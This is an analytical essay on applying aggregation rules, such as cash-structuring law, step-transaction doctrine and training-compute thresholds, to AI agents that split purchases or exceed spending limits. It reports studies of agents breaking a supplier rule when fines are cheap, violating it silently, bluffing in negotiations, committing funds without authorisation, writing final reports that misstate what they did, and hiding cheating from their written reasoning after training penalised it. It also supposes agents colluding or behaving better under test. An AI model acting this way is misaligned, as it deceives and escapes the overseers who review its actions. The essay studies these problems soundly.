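Suppose the purchasing agent buys $90 of paper for one department, a $90 keyboard for another and $90 of first-aid supplies for a third. If the $250 daily limit is a budget, the company should stop the third purchase, because all spending counts against a budget, whatever it is for. But a company may also set a daily limit to keep the agent from splitting a large order that someone should approve. These are three separate orders, so stopping the third would delay the first-aid supplies without preventing a split order.

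The same distinction applies outside purchasing. Du and colleagues mention an agent with permission to restart a computer service. If it does so repeatedly, the service stays unavailable to customers, whatever the reason for each restart. A limit on restarts addresses this harm directly, while a limit on an agent's total number of steps is much cruder because some legitimate tasks are long. RATION sets each limit at the 95th percentile of earlier ordinary runs, so about one in twenty of those runs exceeded it.

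Totals can also mix different kinds of suspicion. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all their policies into the probability that an action breaks at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2) … (1 − π_n)

If 20 policies each give an action a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined figure is about 64%, even though no single policy gave a strong reason to stop the action. The formula treats the policies as independent, although several may be triggered by the same fact. The paper notes that a large set of policies could block useful work in this way, and it recommends testing new policies on real records before enforcing them.

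How much these false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. When a bank adds up a shop's deposits, it files a form, and the shop keeps its money. A company can likewise use a total to ask a person for approval instead of stopping the agent. That works only while the alarms are few, because a large group of agents can produce more requests than anyone can read, and a tired reviewer will approve nearly all of them.

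A total also does not show whether someone knows the limit and plans to stay below it. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan this way, but they call the assumption fragile.

### Adding up training computation

Lawmakers have made a similar choice about how developers build AI models. Some laws use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to decide which models need closer attention. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a group that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's Senate Bill 53 uses a figure ten times higher, 10^26.

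Developers usually train a model in stages, first on a huge body of text and then with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by getting rewards for good results. Under the California statute, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer who uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 2 × 10^25 in the second therefore passes the threshold, even though neither stage does so alone, and regardless of why the developer divided the work.

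It again matters whose acts a court adds up. The statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. If one company carries out the first stage of training and an unrelated company the second, the model gets as much training as if one company had done both, but neither company seems to have used enough computing power to qualify under this definition. The heavier duties apply to a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year. The drafters thus added up revenue across companies under common control, but did not say to do the same for computing power. A court might still treat two companies under common control as one, much as the judges in *True* looked at the family's companies together.

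A fixed threshold also comes to cover more cases over time than it originally did. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. The research organisation Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Inflation has similarly pushed more and more ordinary deposits over the $10,000 cash threshold.

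Computation has a second problem that cash does not. Developers keep learning to get more from each operation, so a very capable model can fall below the line. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a forum comment, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes later training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). California's instruction to add up every stage would therefore not bring those models in. Because the disclosure covers only most of the models, the company's largest may still be above the line.

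Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The objection is weaker if the rule also has a revenue test like California's, which exempts small companies from the heavier duties.

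Another possibility is to measure what training achieved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would leave out the later training that California's lawmakers deliberately included.

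*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using computation only to select models for further scrutiny, such as capability tests. Under that approach, testing a harmless model above the threshold is a tolerable error, but missing a dangerous one below it is worse because nobody examines it. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can fairly easily plan how many operations they will use, but they usually keep their totals secret.

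A ban on deliberate evasion, like the one on structuring, would not cover the efficient models either. A developer whose good methods let it build a powerful model with 8 × 10^25 operations has not divided anything or tried to escape a rule.

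## Whether an AI agent's steps belong to one plan

Some spending limits apply to individual projects, and a running total doesn't show which purchases belong to the same project. Suppose a company's board must approve any project above $50,000. In one month, the company's purchasing agent signs four contracts without anyone asking the board: $20,000 for a server, $18,000 for installing it, $15,000 for software that runs only on that server, and $9,000 for chairs. The three server contracts total $53,000, and the chairs bring the month's spending to $62,000.

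The board's rule doesn't define "project", so the answer depends on how a reviewer groups the contracts. The table covers a case where no contract obliged the company to sign another and the company wanted the server only for this software. In this case, a manager told the agent to set up a sales-forecasting system and, in a separate request, to buy chairs.

| Approach | Contracts counted together | Largest total | Must the board approve? |
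|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | None | $20,000 | No |
| Binding commitment | None | $20,000 | No |
| Mutual interdependence | Server, installation, software | $53,000 | Yes |
| End result | Server, installation, software | $53,000 | Yes |
| Running total for the month | All four | $62,000 | Yes |

Only the running total includes the chairs. They make no difference here, but if the software cost $10,000, the server contracts would come to $48,000, and the chairs would push the running total to $57,000 and send the matter to the board. A monthly total can also miss a real project. If the agent signed the $15,000 software contract on the first day of the next month, the first month's total would be only $47,000, including the chairs.

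### What the agent had committed the company to

To apply the binding commitment test, a reviewer asks whether the company was already obliged to sign the other contracts when the agent signed the server contract. The reviewer can usually answer by reading that contract. But an obligation may cover only part of the project. If the seller had insisted on installing the server itself, the reviewer would count the purchase and installation together as $38,000, still well below the limit. And an agent, like a taxpayer, can escape the test by signing contracts that don't mention one another.

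The appeals judges in *McDonald's* accepted a likely sale in place of a legal duty to sell, but they could only estimate how likely the sale was. A company might be able to measure how likely an agent was to take a later step, by restarting the agent many times from just after it signed the server contract and counting how often it went on to buy the software.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a related method for finding the step that caused an agent to fail. The software keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, has the agent decide again at one step, and lets it continue from there. It repeats this many times for each step and records how often the failure recurs. A new decision at an early step also leads to new decisions at every later step, so many early steps appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step at which deciding again still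 makes a measurable difference and after which the outcome is largely settled.

If the server contract was that point, the rest of the project was nearly certain to follow, and the agent should have gone to the board before signing. This test is more useful to a board than a test of legal duty, because the board wants to hear about a project while it can still stop the project. But the company would have to decide how likely the later contracts must be, and the contracts wouldn't give a figure.

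### Whether a step was useful alone

To test for mutual interdependence, the reviewer asks whether each step would have been worth taking without the others. Installation and the software are both worthless without a server. The server is harder to judge because it needs installing but might then be able to store files or run other programs.

Judges in the tax cases have treated one-way dependence differently. In *Linton*, the gift to the children depended on the family company, but the company did not depend on the gift, and the judges kept the steps separate. By that reasoning, a server with other uses would be counted separately from the software. The server and its installation would total $38,000 and the software $15,000, so the board would not have to approve either. In *Security Industrial*, however, the judges looked for an independent justification for each step. The software has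 none, so a reviewer who followed them would count all three contracts together. A company that adopts this test should say in advance whether one-way dependence is enough to combine steps.

An engineer can say what else the server could do, but it is harder to know whether the agent would have bought the server if the software had not been available. The judges in *McDonald's* had to infer the answer to a similar question from past negotiations, because nobody could repeat them. A company can sometimes rerun its agent without the software available and see whether it still buys the server.

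### Rerunning the agent without the later step

Suppose the company saved the agent's state just before the agent signed the server contract. It runs 20 copies from that state with nothing changed, and another 20 with the supplier's catalogue altered to list the software as discontinued. If 19 of the unchanged copies buy the server and only two of the others do, the server purchase depended on the software. If both groups order chairs equally often, the chair order was independent of the software. The unchanged copies are necessary because an agent may decide differently on a second run for reasons unrelated to the software.

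Researchers have used reruns mainly to find out why agents fail, but the technique is similar. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Their software restores the exact state before a chosen step, replaces one action, and has the same agent continue five times. It also runs five continuations from the agent's original action and subtracts their success rate from that of the corrected runs, to avoid crediting the correction with successes that came from luck on a second try.

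Canale and Soulis asked 13 AI models to choose corrections for 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. The highest-scoring model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than replaying the original action did. Changing a single action can therefore measurably affect the outcome of even a long run. But they had discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because restarting them did not reproduce the original outcome reliably enough. If an agent is that erratic, a company could learn only how probable the server purchase would have been without the software.

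Instead of making the later step unavailable, the company could make it unnecessary. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an intended outcome by what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow without her, she would no longer want to water them. In their example of a robot that fetches coffee, getting the beans and operating the machine are also intended, because the robot could skip either step if somebody else had already done it.

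For the purchasing agent, this would mean telling 20 copies that the company already has a working forecasting system. If they no longer buy the server, installation or software but still order the chairs, those three contracts were for the forecasting system and the chairs were for something else. This could group the contracts correctly even if the server had other uses. But it works only if the agent adapts to the news, because an agent following a fixed shopping list would buy the server regardless. Ward and colleagues' formal definition also covers only a single decision, so applying it to a series of contracts goes beyond what they established.

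### How faithful a rerun can be

A saved state may leave out something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script instead of an AI model, so no difference could come from a model.

Copies restored from the same saved state agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tools failed. When the researchers saved that position too, every restored copy matched the original.

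A company that compared its reruns only with one another would have missed this error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often unaltered reruns match the original run, and they found no such measurement in the earlier methods they reviewed. Canale and Soulis come close to this measurement, because their software checks that it can reproduce every recorded observation exactly before it changes anything. The error may not always matter. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, the final grade was the same in every case, although they did not measure what happens when a model makes the decisions.

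Other differences are harder to remove. Shah points out that models on a provider's shared computers can give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to make them most predictable. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, adds that irreversible operations and changes in outside services limit how exactly an earlier state can be recovered. A purchasing agent faces both of these limits because it signs binding contracts with sellers who change their prices. The company would have to rerun it with simulated sellers, and the results would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

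Even a perfect rerun would show only what the agent took into account. Suppose the agent never checks for software until the server has arrived. It will buy the server in both groups, so the purchase will look independent of the software even though the server would have been useless without that software. The engineer's answer should prevail under the mutual interdependence test, because that test depends on a reasonable reading of objective facts. The rerun is better evidence for the end result test, which depends on what somebody intended.

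### When one instruction covers everything

Under the end result test, a reviewer can begin with the task instruction. This is an advantage over most tax cases, because somebody usually wrote down the intended result before the agent started. In *King Enterprises*, the judges had to infer a merger plan from the timing of the deal.

An agent's own statement of its plan is weaker evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log of actions, the agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. When agents stated a plan both in a task list and in prose, the two versions often differed considerably.

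The agents' final reports were no better. They mentioned only about one action in eleven, and the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done. A reviewer who relied on the report could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had followed its plan.

The instruction has a different problem in that it can cover almost everything the agent does. The coding sessions contained a median of 59 actions, most of them presumably meant to help with the developer's request. Rosenberg's objection that the end result test can join almost anything therefore applies to nearly every agent.

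The result can also depend on how the instruction is worded. "Set up the forecasting system" covers the three server contracts. "Get the new sales office ready" covers the chairs as well, which brings the total to $62,000. "Handle our purchasing this year" would make a year's spending one project. A manager who wanted to avoid the board could instead give the agent a separate instruction for each contract, and then the instructions would not link the contracts.

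One reply is that joining too many steps into one plan is usually harmless. An agent may read a price list, compare two servers and email a supplier as parts of one plan, but the same limits apply whether or not a reviewer joins those actions. On this view, the reviewer should join steps only when a rule would otherwise fail to serve its purpose.

Some tax scholars have proposed something similar. Under Thomas Litz's "purposive analysis", as Grossberg describes it, a court would establish what the parties intended and what the tax provision was for, then decide whether the two were consistent. Karen Brown would have courts join steps when the taxpayer controls the transaction and its result subverts the statute's intent.

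The company's board can say what its own limit is for, whereas the judges in *Liberty Global* had to argue about what Congress wanted. If the board wants to protect the company's cash, all four contracts matter, and a running total is enough. If it wants to review systems that the company will depend on for years, the chairs don't matter, but it still has to know whether the software and the server are part of the same system. A reviewer who knows the rule's purpose therefore knows why to group contracts, and often which test to use, but may still not know which contracts to group.

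The reviewer also cannot settle this by calculating how much each contract contributed to exceeding the limit. When several steps cause a failure only in combination, Shah divides responsibility with the Shapley value, which averages the difference a step makes over every order in which the steps could be added. With the original prices, the total exceeds $50,000 only if it includes all three server contracts, so each is responsible for a third of the breach and the chairs for none. If the software cost $10,000, the total would exceed the limit only with all four contracts, and the chairs would be responsible for a quarter, even though they would have no more to do with the server than before.

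### Plans that a person and an agent share

The philosopher Michael Bratman defines a plan more narrowly than as a set of acts that all serve one result. According to Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), he sees a plan as a commitment that shapes later reasoning by ruling out some options and guiding the smaller intentions that fill in the details. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) contrasts this commitment with a desire, which is only a preference for some state of affairs. Someone with an intention does not reconsider every possible action at each moment. Computer scientists later built the idea into formal models of agents with beliefs, desires and intentions.

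Yao does not apply this account to spending limits, but it suggests another way to separate the chairs from the server. After the agent chose the server, it had reason to consider only software that would run on that server and to stop comparing other ways of running a forecasting system. Choosing the server did not narrow the choice of chairs. A reviewer could look in the trajectory for searches that the agent narrowed or dropped because of an earlier purchase. This would keep the chairs out of the project even if the instruction was to get the whole sales office ready. The reviewer would have to ignore the shared budget, though, because every purchase leaves less money for the next, and counting that as a link would join all the purchases again.

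When a person and an agent share the work, they may not share a plan. Bratman's account of people acting together has five conditions:

- Each intends that they do the activity together.
- Each one's plan for reaching the goal includes the other's contribution.
- Each adjusts to what the other does.
- Each stays committed for as long as the other does.
- Each knows that all of this is true of both of them.

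Yao does not think current AI systems meet these conditions. But they can act as if they do by adjusting to feedback and dividing a goal into steps, and people may then trust them as they would a competent partner. Yao uses the conditions to find where a shared task went wrong, so that courts can decide who should pay for the harm.

To do this, Yao would have courts ask four questions about the harmful step, using the agent's log:

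1. Did a person give the agent an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or legally consequential, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

The first two concern whether the step belonged to the task, and the others whether the agent should have taken it. Yao illustrates the difference with the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If the log shows that the agent chose the sponsorship to get him into the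 event, Yao would treat it as part of the task Heyneman had set, even though Heyneman had not authorized it.

The distinction also affects how the board's limit applies. Suppose the manager had asked only for a server that could run sales forecasts, and the agent decided on its own that this required new software. The manager never intended a $53,000 project, so a reviewer who looked only for the manager's original intention might leave the software out. A reviewer who asked Yao's second question would count it, because the agent bought it as a means to what the manager wanted. That seems the better answer for this rule, since the board needs to know how large the project is, regardless of who decided to add the software. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found agents' accounts of their own work unreliable, so the reviewer should trace the connection through tool calls where possible, not through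 declared subgoals.

Yao has not tested the framework against court decisions, and it deals with liability for harm, not approval limits. Still, it would help to follow Yao's recommendation that agents describe any financially material act and get a person's confirmation before taking it. But a manager who approves $20,000, then $18,000, then $15,000 may never notice the total, so the agent would have to show the expected cost of the whole system before signing the server contract, while the board can still refuse the project.

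## Whether an AI agent's purpose can be proved

The crime of structuring requires that someone divide transactions to escape a rule, and a rule for AI agents modelled on it would require the same purpose. A reviewer could show that several purchases belong to one project without showing that anyone divided the project for that purpose.

Suppose a state requires companies to use environmentally certified suppliers for any purchase above $1,000. A company's agent needs toner that costs $2,800 from an uncertified supplier and at least $5,200 from a certified one. The agent buys it from the uncertified supplier in three orders of about $933 each. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports an experiment with the same rule and prices, but its agents only recommended a supplier and did not split orders.

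### Whose purpose counts

An employee may have told the agent to keep each order below $1,000 so that the rule would not apply. In that case the employee had the purpose, and the agent was only the means. Criminal law can treat someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime as having committed it directly. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) draws on this doctrine for AI systems.

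The company's purpose is less clear if it only told the agent to keep costs down. That instruction gives the agent a reason to avoid certified suppliers, but a company can want cheap toner without meaning to evade the rule. An intent to evade is even harder to attribute to the developer, which may have trained the model to make purchases efficiently without knowing about this state's rule.

Suppose no person involved meant to evade the rule, but the agent split the order anyway. At least in California, the company could not defeat a civil claim merely by blaming the agent. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a law signed there in October 2025 that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The paper also cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that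 its website chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. But the law and the ruling only remove a defence. A prosecutor who had to prove intent to evade would still need to show that the intent existed, and only the agent is left as a possible source of it.

### Whether an agent can break a law at all

Supporters of law-following AI want developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally for the people they serve. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) calls one obstacle to this the Law-Grounding Problem. The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so it currently has no legal duties to obey.

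One solution, which O'Keefe calls the Fictive Approach, is to treat an agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have. Some statutes already use this device. Kolt notes in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to conduct by an AI model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

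This works badly for structuring, as the toner orders show. A human who placed them might have been evading the rule or supplying three offices. The orders look the same either way, so a court would have to decide the imaginary human's purpose, which is the question it was trying to answer.

O'Keefe also objects to the Fictive Approach because agents may soon do things no human can, such as copying themselves or erasing their own memory, and jurors would struggle to say whether a human who did the same would be guilty. O'Keefe therefore prefers an Actual Approach in at least some cases, which would impose legal duties directly on agents without giving them rights. Courts would no longer need the imaginary human, but they would still need a definition of an agent's purpose. O'Keefe accepts that courts may have to develop new doctrines on agents' mental states and on when several copies of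 a model count as one actor.

A law-following agent would also have to judge its user's purpose before it acted. If a shopkeeper asks the agent to schedule a $9,000 cash deposit for every evening, it should refuse only if she wants to avoid the bank's reports. The agent has less evidence of her purpose than a jury would, because most of the deposits have not happened yet.

### Inferring purpose from behaviour

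Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think courts can deal with agents without deciding whether they have minds. Courts already infer people's intent from their conduct and attribute intent to corporations. Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a legal tool for assigning responsibility, and that a court can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose without doing so for others. They propose five factors:

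- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the agent's actions went beyond what a human had told it to do.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it kept pursuing an objective and adapted to obstacles.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its designers built it to win people's trust or emotional engagement.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
- **Deployment context:** whether it works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people.

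Responsibility would then fall on the developers, the companies that deploy or integrate the system, and the users, according to what each controlled. Gervais and Nay reject criminal liability for the agent itself, because nobody can punish, deter or shame it. Lee and colleagues note that the five factors are not yet a recognised legal test.

Some critics object that a court that attributes intent to an agent in effect makes it a person. Gervais and Nay reply that personhood brings a set of rights and duties, whereas their approach gives the agent none and leaves a human or a company responsible. O'Keefe's argument about legal duties raises a different problem, because an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee committed one, and an agent with no duties cannot commit a wrong. Gervais and Nay can partly avoid this by using the agent's conduct as evidence about the company's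 own choices.

However, the five factors are a poor guide to structuring because only autonomy and persistence are closely related to purpose. The others are reasons to make a company pay for harm. For example, an agent is no more likely to have split an order on purpose if nobody can explain how it works.

An agent's persistence may be evidence of a goal other than the one in question. Gervais and Nay asked an agent to build a web server with a login system and disrupted its work, for instance by removing software it needed or corrupting its settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, though it sometimes gave up. It succeeded more often when every kind of failure occurred together than when the failures were mild, because it abandoned its first method entirely and tried something new, such as another programming language. This is good evidence that the agent was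 trying to build a server. Equal persistence in buying toner would show that an agent intended to buy toner, but would not show any intention about the supplier rule.

The other experiment is more relevant. Two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to bluff. An agent can therefore adopt a dishonest method that serves its instructions but is not part of them, as it would if it evaded the supplier rule. An AI coding agent ran both experiments in controlled settings and made the first evaluation of the results with little human steering.

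Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, also define intentionality by behaviour: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. They stress that these properties depend on how developers design a system. This dependence is a reason to hold a developer partly responsible for an agent that plans weeks ahead, but it does not show what any particular plan was for.

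Mukherjee and Chang look at how the system operates. Their framework, Operational Agency, uses an agent's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety features for reasonable care. A court would place these on a graph of everyone involved, human and AI, and trace the harm back to human choices. In their example, a user asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it creates several ScraperBots that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for copying, and none of the bots can be a defendant.

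In the toner case, the safety features would be easiest to examine. If the company had no check that added up related orders, a court could call the company careless. The court would learn less from the agent's goal-directedness, because almost every agent pursues a goal. Mukherjee and Chang think an agent's operations can reveal human choices because developers train it on rewards that reflect human decisions. That inference is weak when training produced behavior that nobody chose or noticed.

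Both frameworks are better at establishing carelessness than purpose. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have used in writing their criminal laws, ranks fault from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Gervais and Nay argue that a company is reckless if it knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk with an agent, and that a court may treat it as knowing what it deliberately avoided finding out. Neither finding would prove the purpose that structuring requires. Gervais and Nay suggest that a legislature could instead make it an offence to deploy a badly controlled agent in a high-risk setting, but they warn that a broad offence would discourage innovation. They would keep criminal law as a last resort.

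### What instructions and orders can prove

A reviewer can start with the agent's instructions. A message telling the agent to stay below $1,000 so that the rule does not apply is nearly conclusive evidence of the writer's purpose. The absence of such a message is weaker evidence of innocence, because agents sometimes break a rule even when the request does not mention it.

Okamoto and colleagues tested this with 12 AI models, each acting as a purchasing assistant called Penny in a simulated workplace chat. The models' instructions included the supplier rule and a directive to keep costs down. In trials where an employee said the purchase was urgent, the rule had neutral wording and the stated fine was small, no model recommended a certified supplier more than 9% of the time. Telling the models to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one of the 12. Calling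 a purchase urgent is not a request to break the law, so no one could tell from the employee's message why the agent broke it.

A pattern of orders just below the limit is suspicious, though less so than MacPherson's $9,000 deposits, because an agent can split an order with almost no effort. A reviewer needs to know how the agent places orders when no limit is at stake. If it always orders separately for each office, three orders of $933 are very weak evidence that it was trying to avoid the limit.

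### Moving the threshold

A company can often find out an agent's purpose by running copies of the agent with a different limit. The table shows how a reviewer should expect the copies to order the $2,800 of toner if they split orders to avoid the rule, and how if they split them because three offices need deliveries.

| Purchases that need a certified supplier | Splitting to avoid the rule | Splitting for three offices |
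|---|---|---|
| Above $1,000 | Three orders of about $933 | Three orders |
| Above $1,500 | Two orders of $1,400 | Three orders |
| Above $3,000 | One order of $2,800 | Three orders |

If the number of orders changes with the threshold, the threshold is affecting the agent's behaviour. The agent could still be innocent, for instance if it takes the figure as a recommended order size. The company can check by keeping the limit at $1,000 and making a certified supplier the cheapest. Splitting the order then saves nothing, so copies that still split it are probably not trying to avoid certified suppliers.

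A court could not repeat MacPherson's deposits under a $15,000 reporting threshold to see whether he would have acted differently. Agents can be tested this way. Okamoto and colleagues kept the supplier rule the same but varied its wording, the size of the fine and the chance of an audit, repeating each request 25 times. Across these conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

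Ten of the 12 models always complied when told that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, with no mention of a fine. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. A certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest one, so an unlikely fine of $2,400 was cheaper on average than obeying. The regulation was equally binding each time, so the model's behaviour followed the cost of breaking it.

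With 25 repetitions, each percentage has a confidence interval about 20 points wide, which is too narrow to explain a fall of 66 points. The results may not apply to current agents, because ten of the twelve models had freely downloadable weights and the other two were not their developers' strongest. In early December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published tests of how often agents cheat on tasks, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Because rates differ this much between models, a company has to test the model it uses.

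Repeated trials also measure a tendency, while a court or a manager usually has to judge one purchase. Suppose 60 of 100 copies split the order when the limit is $1,000, and 40 of 100 split it when there is no limit. If the limit never discourages splitting, it accounts for 20 of the 60 splits. In general, if p₁ is the rate with the limit and p₀ the rate without it, the share of splits due to the limit is:

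(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here one-third of the splits are due to the limit, so the agent would probably have split this particular order anyway. The trials would justify changing the agent, but they would not prove that it evaded the rule on this occasion. If no copies split the order without the limit, 100% of the splits would be due to the limit, and the case would be much stronger.

### What the agent wrote

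Many models write out their reasoning before they act. An agent that writes "three orders will keep us below the limit, so we can use the cheap supplier" has provided better evidence of its purpose than most prosecutors get, though that evidence may not be conclusive.

Agents are often this open. Okamoto and colleagues classified the reasons given in 6,743 responses that broke the supplier rule, and 96% of the responses mentioned the rule. The other 4% recommended an uncertified supplier on grounds such as price without mentioning it. These silent violations made up between 1.6% and 7.4% of each model's violations, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four most compliant. A company that chose a model for its compliance could therefore find the model's occasional violations harder to detect.

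A developer can also make a model's written reasoning less informative without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of terms associated with cheating fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its cheating that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

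Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google uses the result to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

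A written plan to evade a rule is strong evidence of an agent's purpose, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence of innocence. How weak depends on how the developer trained the model, so a reviewer should ask about the training before relying on the record. A mention of the rule proves little by itself, because an agent that is trying to comply will mention it too.

Using written reasoning as evidence could also make it less useful. If companies lose lawsuits because their agents wrote down incriminating plans, developers will have a financial reason to train models not to write them down. Some reasoning may never be written down at all. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI planned to give its Astra model a technique called recurrent depth, which lets the model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning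 steps. Trials with a different threshold do not have this weakness, because they depend on what the agent does. However, an agent that recognised the trial as a test might behave better than usual.

### When nobody intended the total

Sometimes there is no wrongful purpose to prove. Suppose a company has $150,000 in its bank account and has promised the bank to keep at least $100,000 there. Three agents pay bills for separate departments, and each may spend up to $20,000 a day. One afternoon, each pays a genuine bill of $20,000, and the balance falls to $90,000. No agent knew about the other payments, and nobody wanted to break the promise. A reviewer who looked for a wrongful purpose would find no wrongdoing, but could still find a breach under a rule that adds up the payments.

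The rule that adds up payments is the right one for judging the bank's position, because the promise was about the balance. The purpose test is appropriate if the bank accuses the company of deception or the company is deciding whether to discipline a manager.

Both answers can therefore be correct, as long as they lead to different consequences. The law on cash already works this way, because a bank may have to report deposits by a customer who has committed no offence.

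Adding separate orders together gives the wrong answer when the rule doesn't apply to their total. Suppose three departments each need $933 of toner, and their agents order it separately from the uncertified supplier. Unless the state requires a company to combine its departments' orders, only an intent to evade the rule would justify treating the three orders as one purchase.

It may be hard to tell whether such agents acted independently. O'Keefe expects that copies of a model may become able to predict one another's reasoning almost perfectly. Three copies could then each order a third of the toner without exchanging a message, each expecting the others to order the rest. Their records would look just like those of three agents that knew nothing of one another. A reviewer could rerun one copy after telling it that no other agent will order toner. If it now orders the full $2,800 worth,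 its original order depended on what it expected the others to do.

The company's position also changes once it learns what its agents are doing. It may have had no reason to expect its balance to fall below $100,000 the first time. If it then doesn't change the agents, the next breach is at least careless and may be reckless. If managers discover that the agents are splitting toner orders to avoid the supplier rule, and let them continue because it saves money, the managers have adopted a purpose that nobody had at the start.

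Training can produce the same habit without anyone noticing. If a developer rewards agents for low costs, agents that happen to split orders around such rules will earn more reward, and training will strengthen the habit. Trials with a different threshold could show that the agent's orders change with the limit, even though no employee, manager or developer wanted them to. It would be wrong to punish any of those people for evasion they neither intended nor knew about. The company should still treat the three orders as one purchase, buy from a certified supplier next time, and stop using the agent for such orders until the developer corrects the habit.
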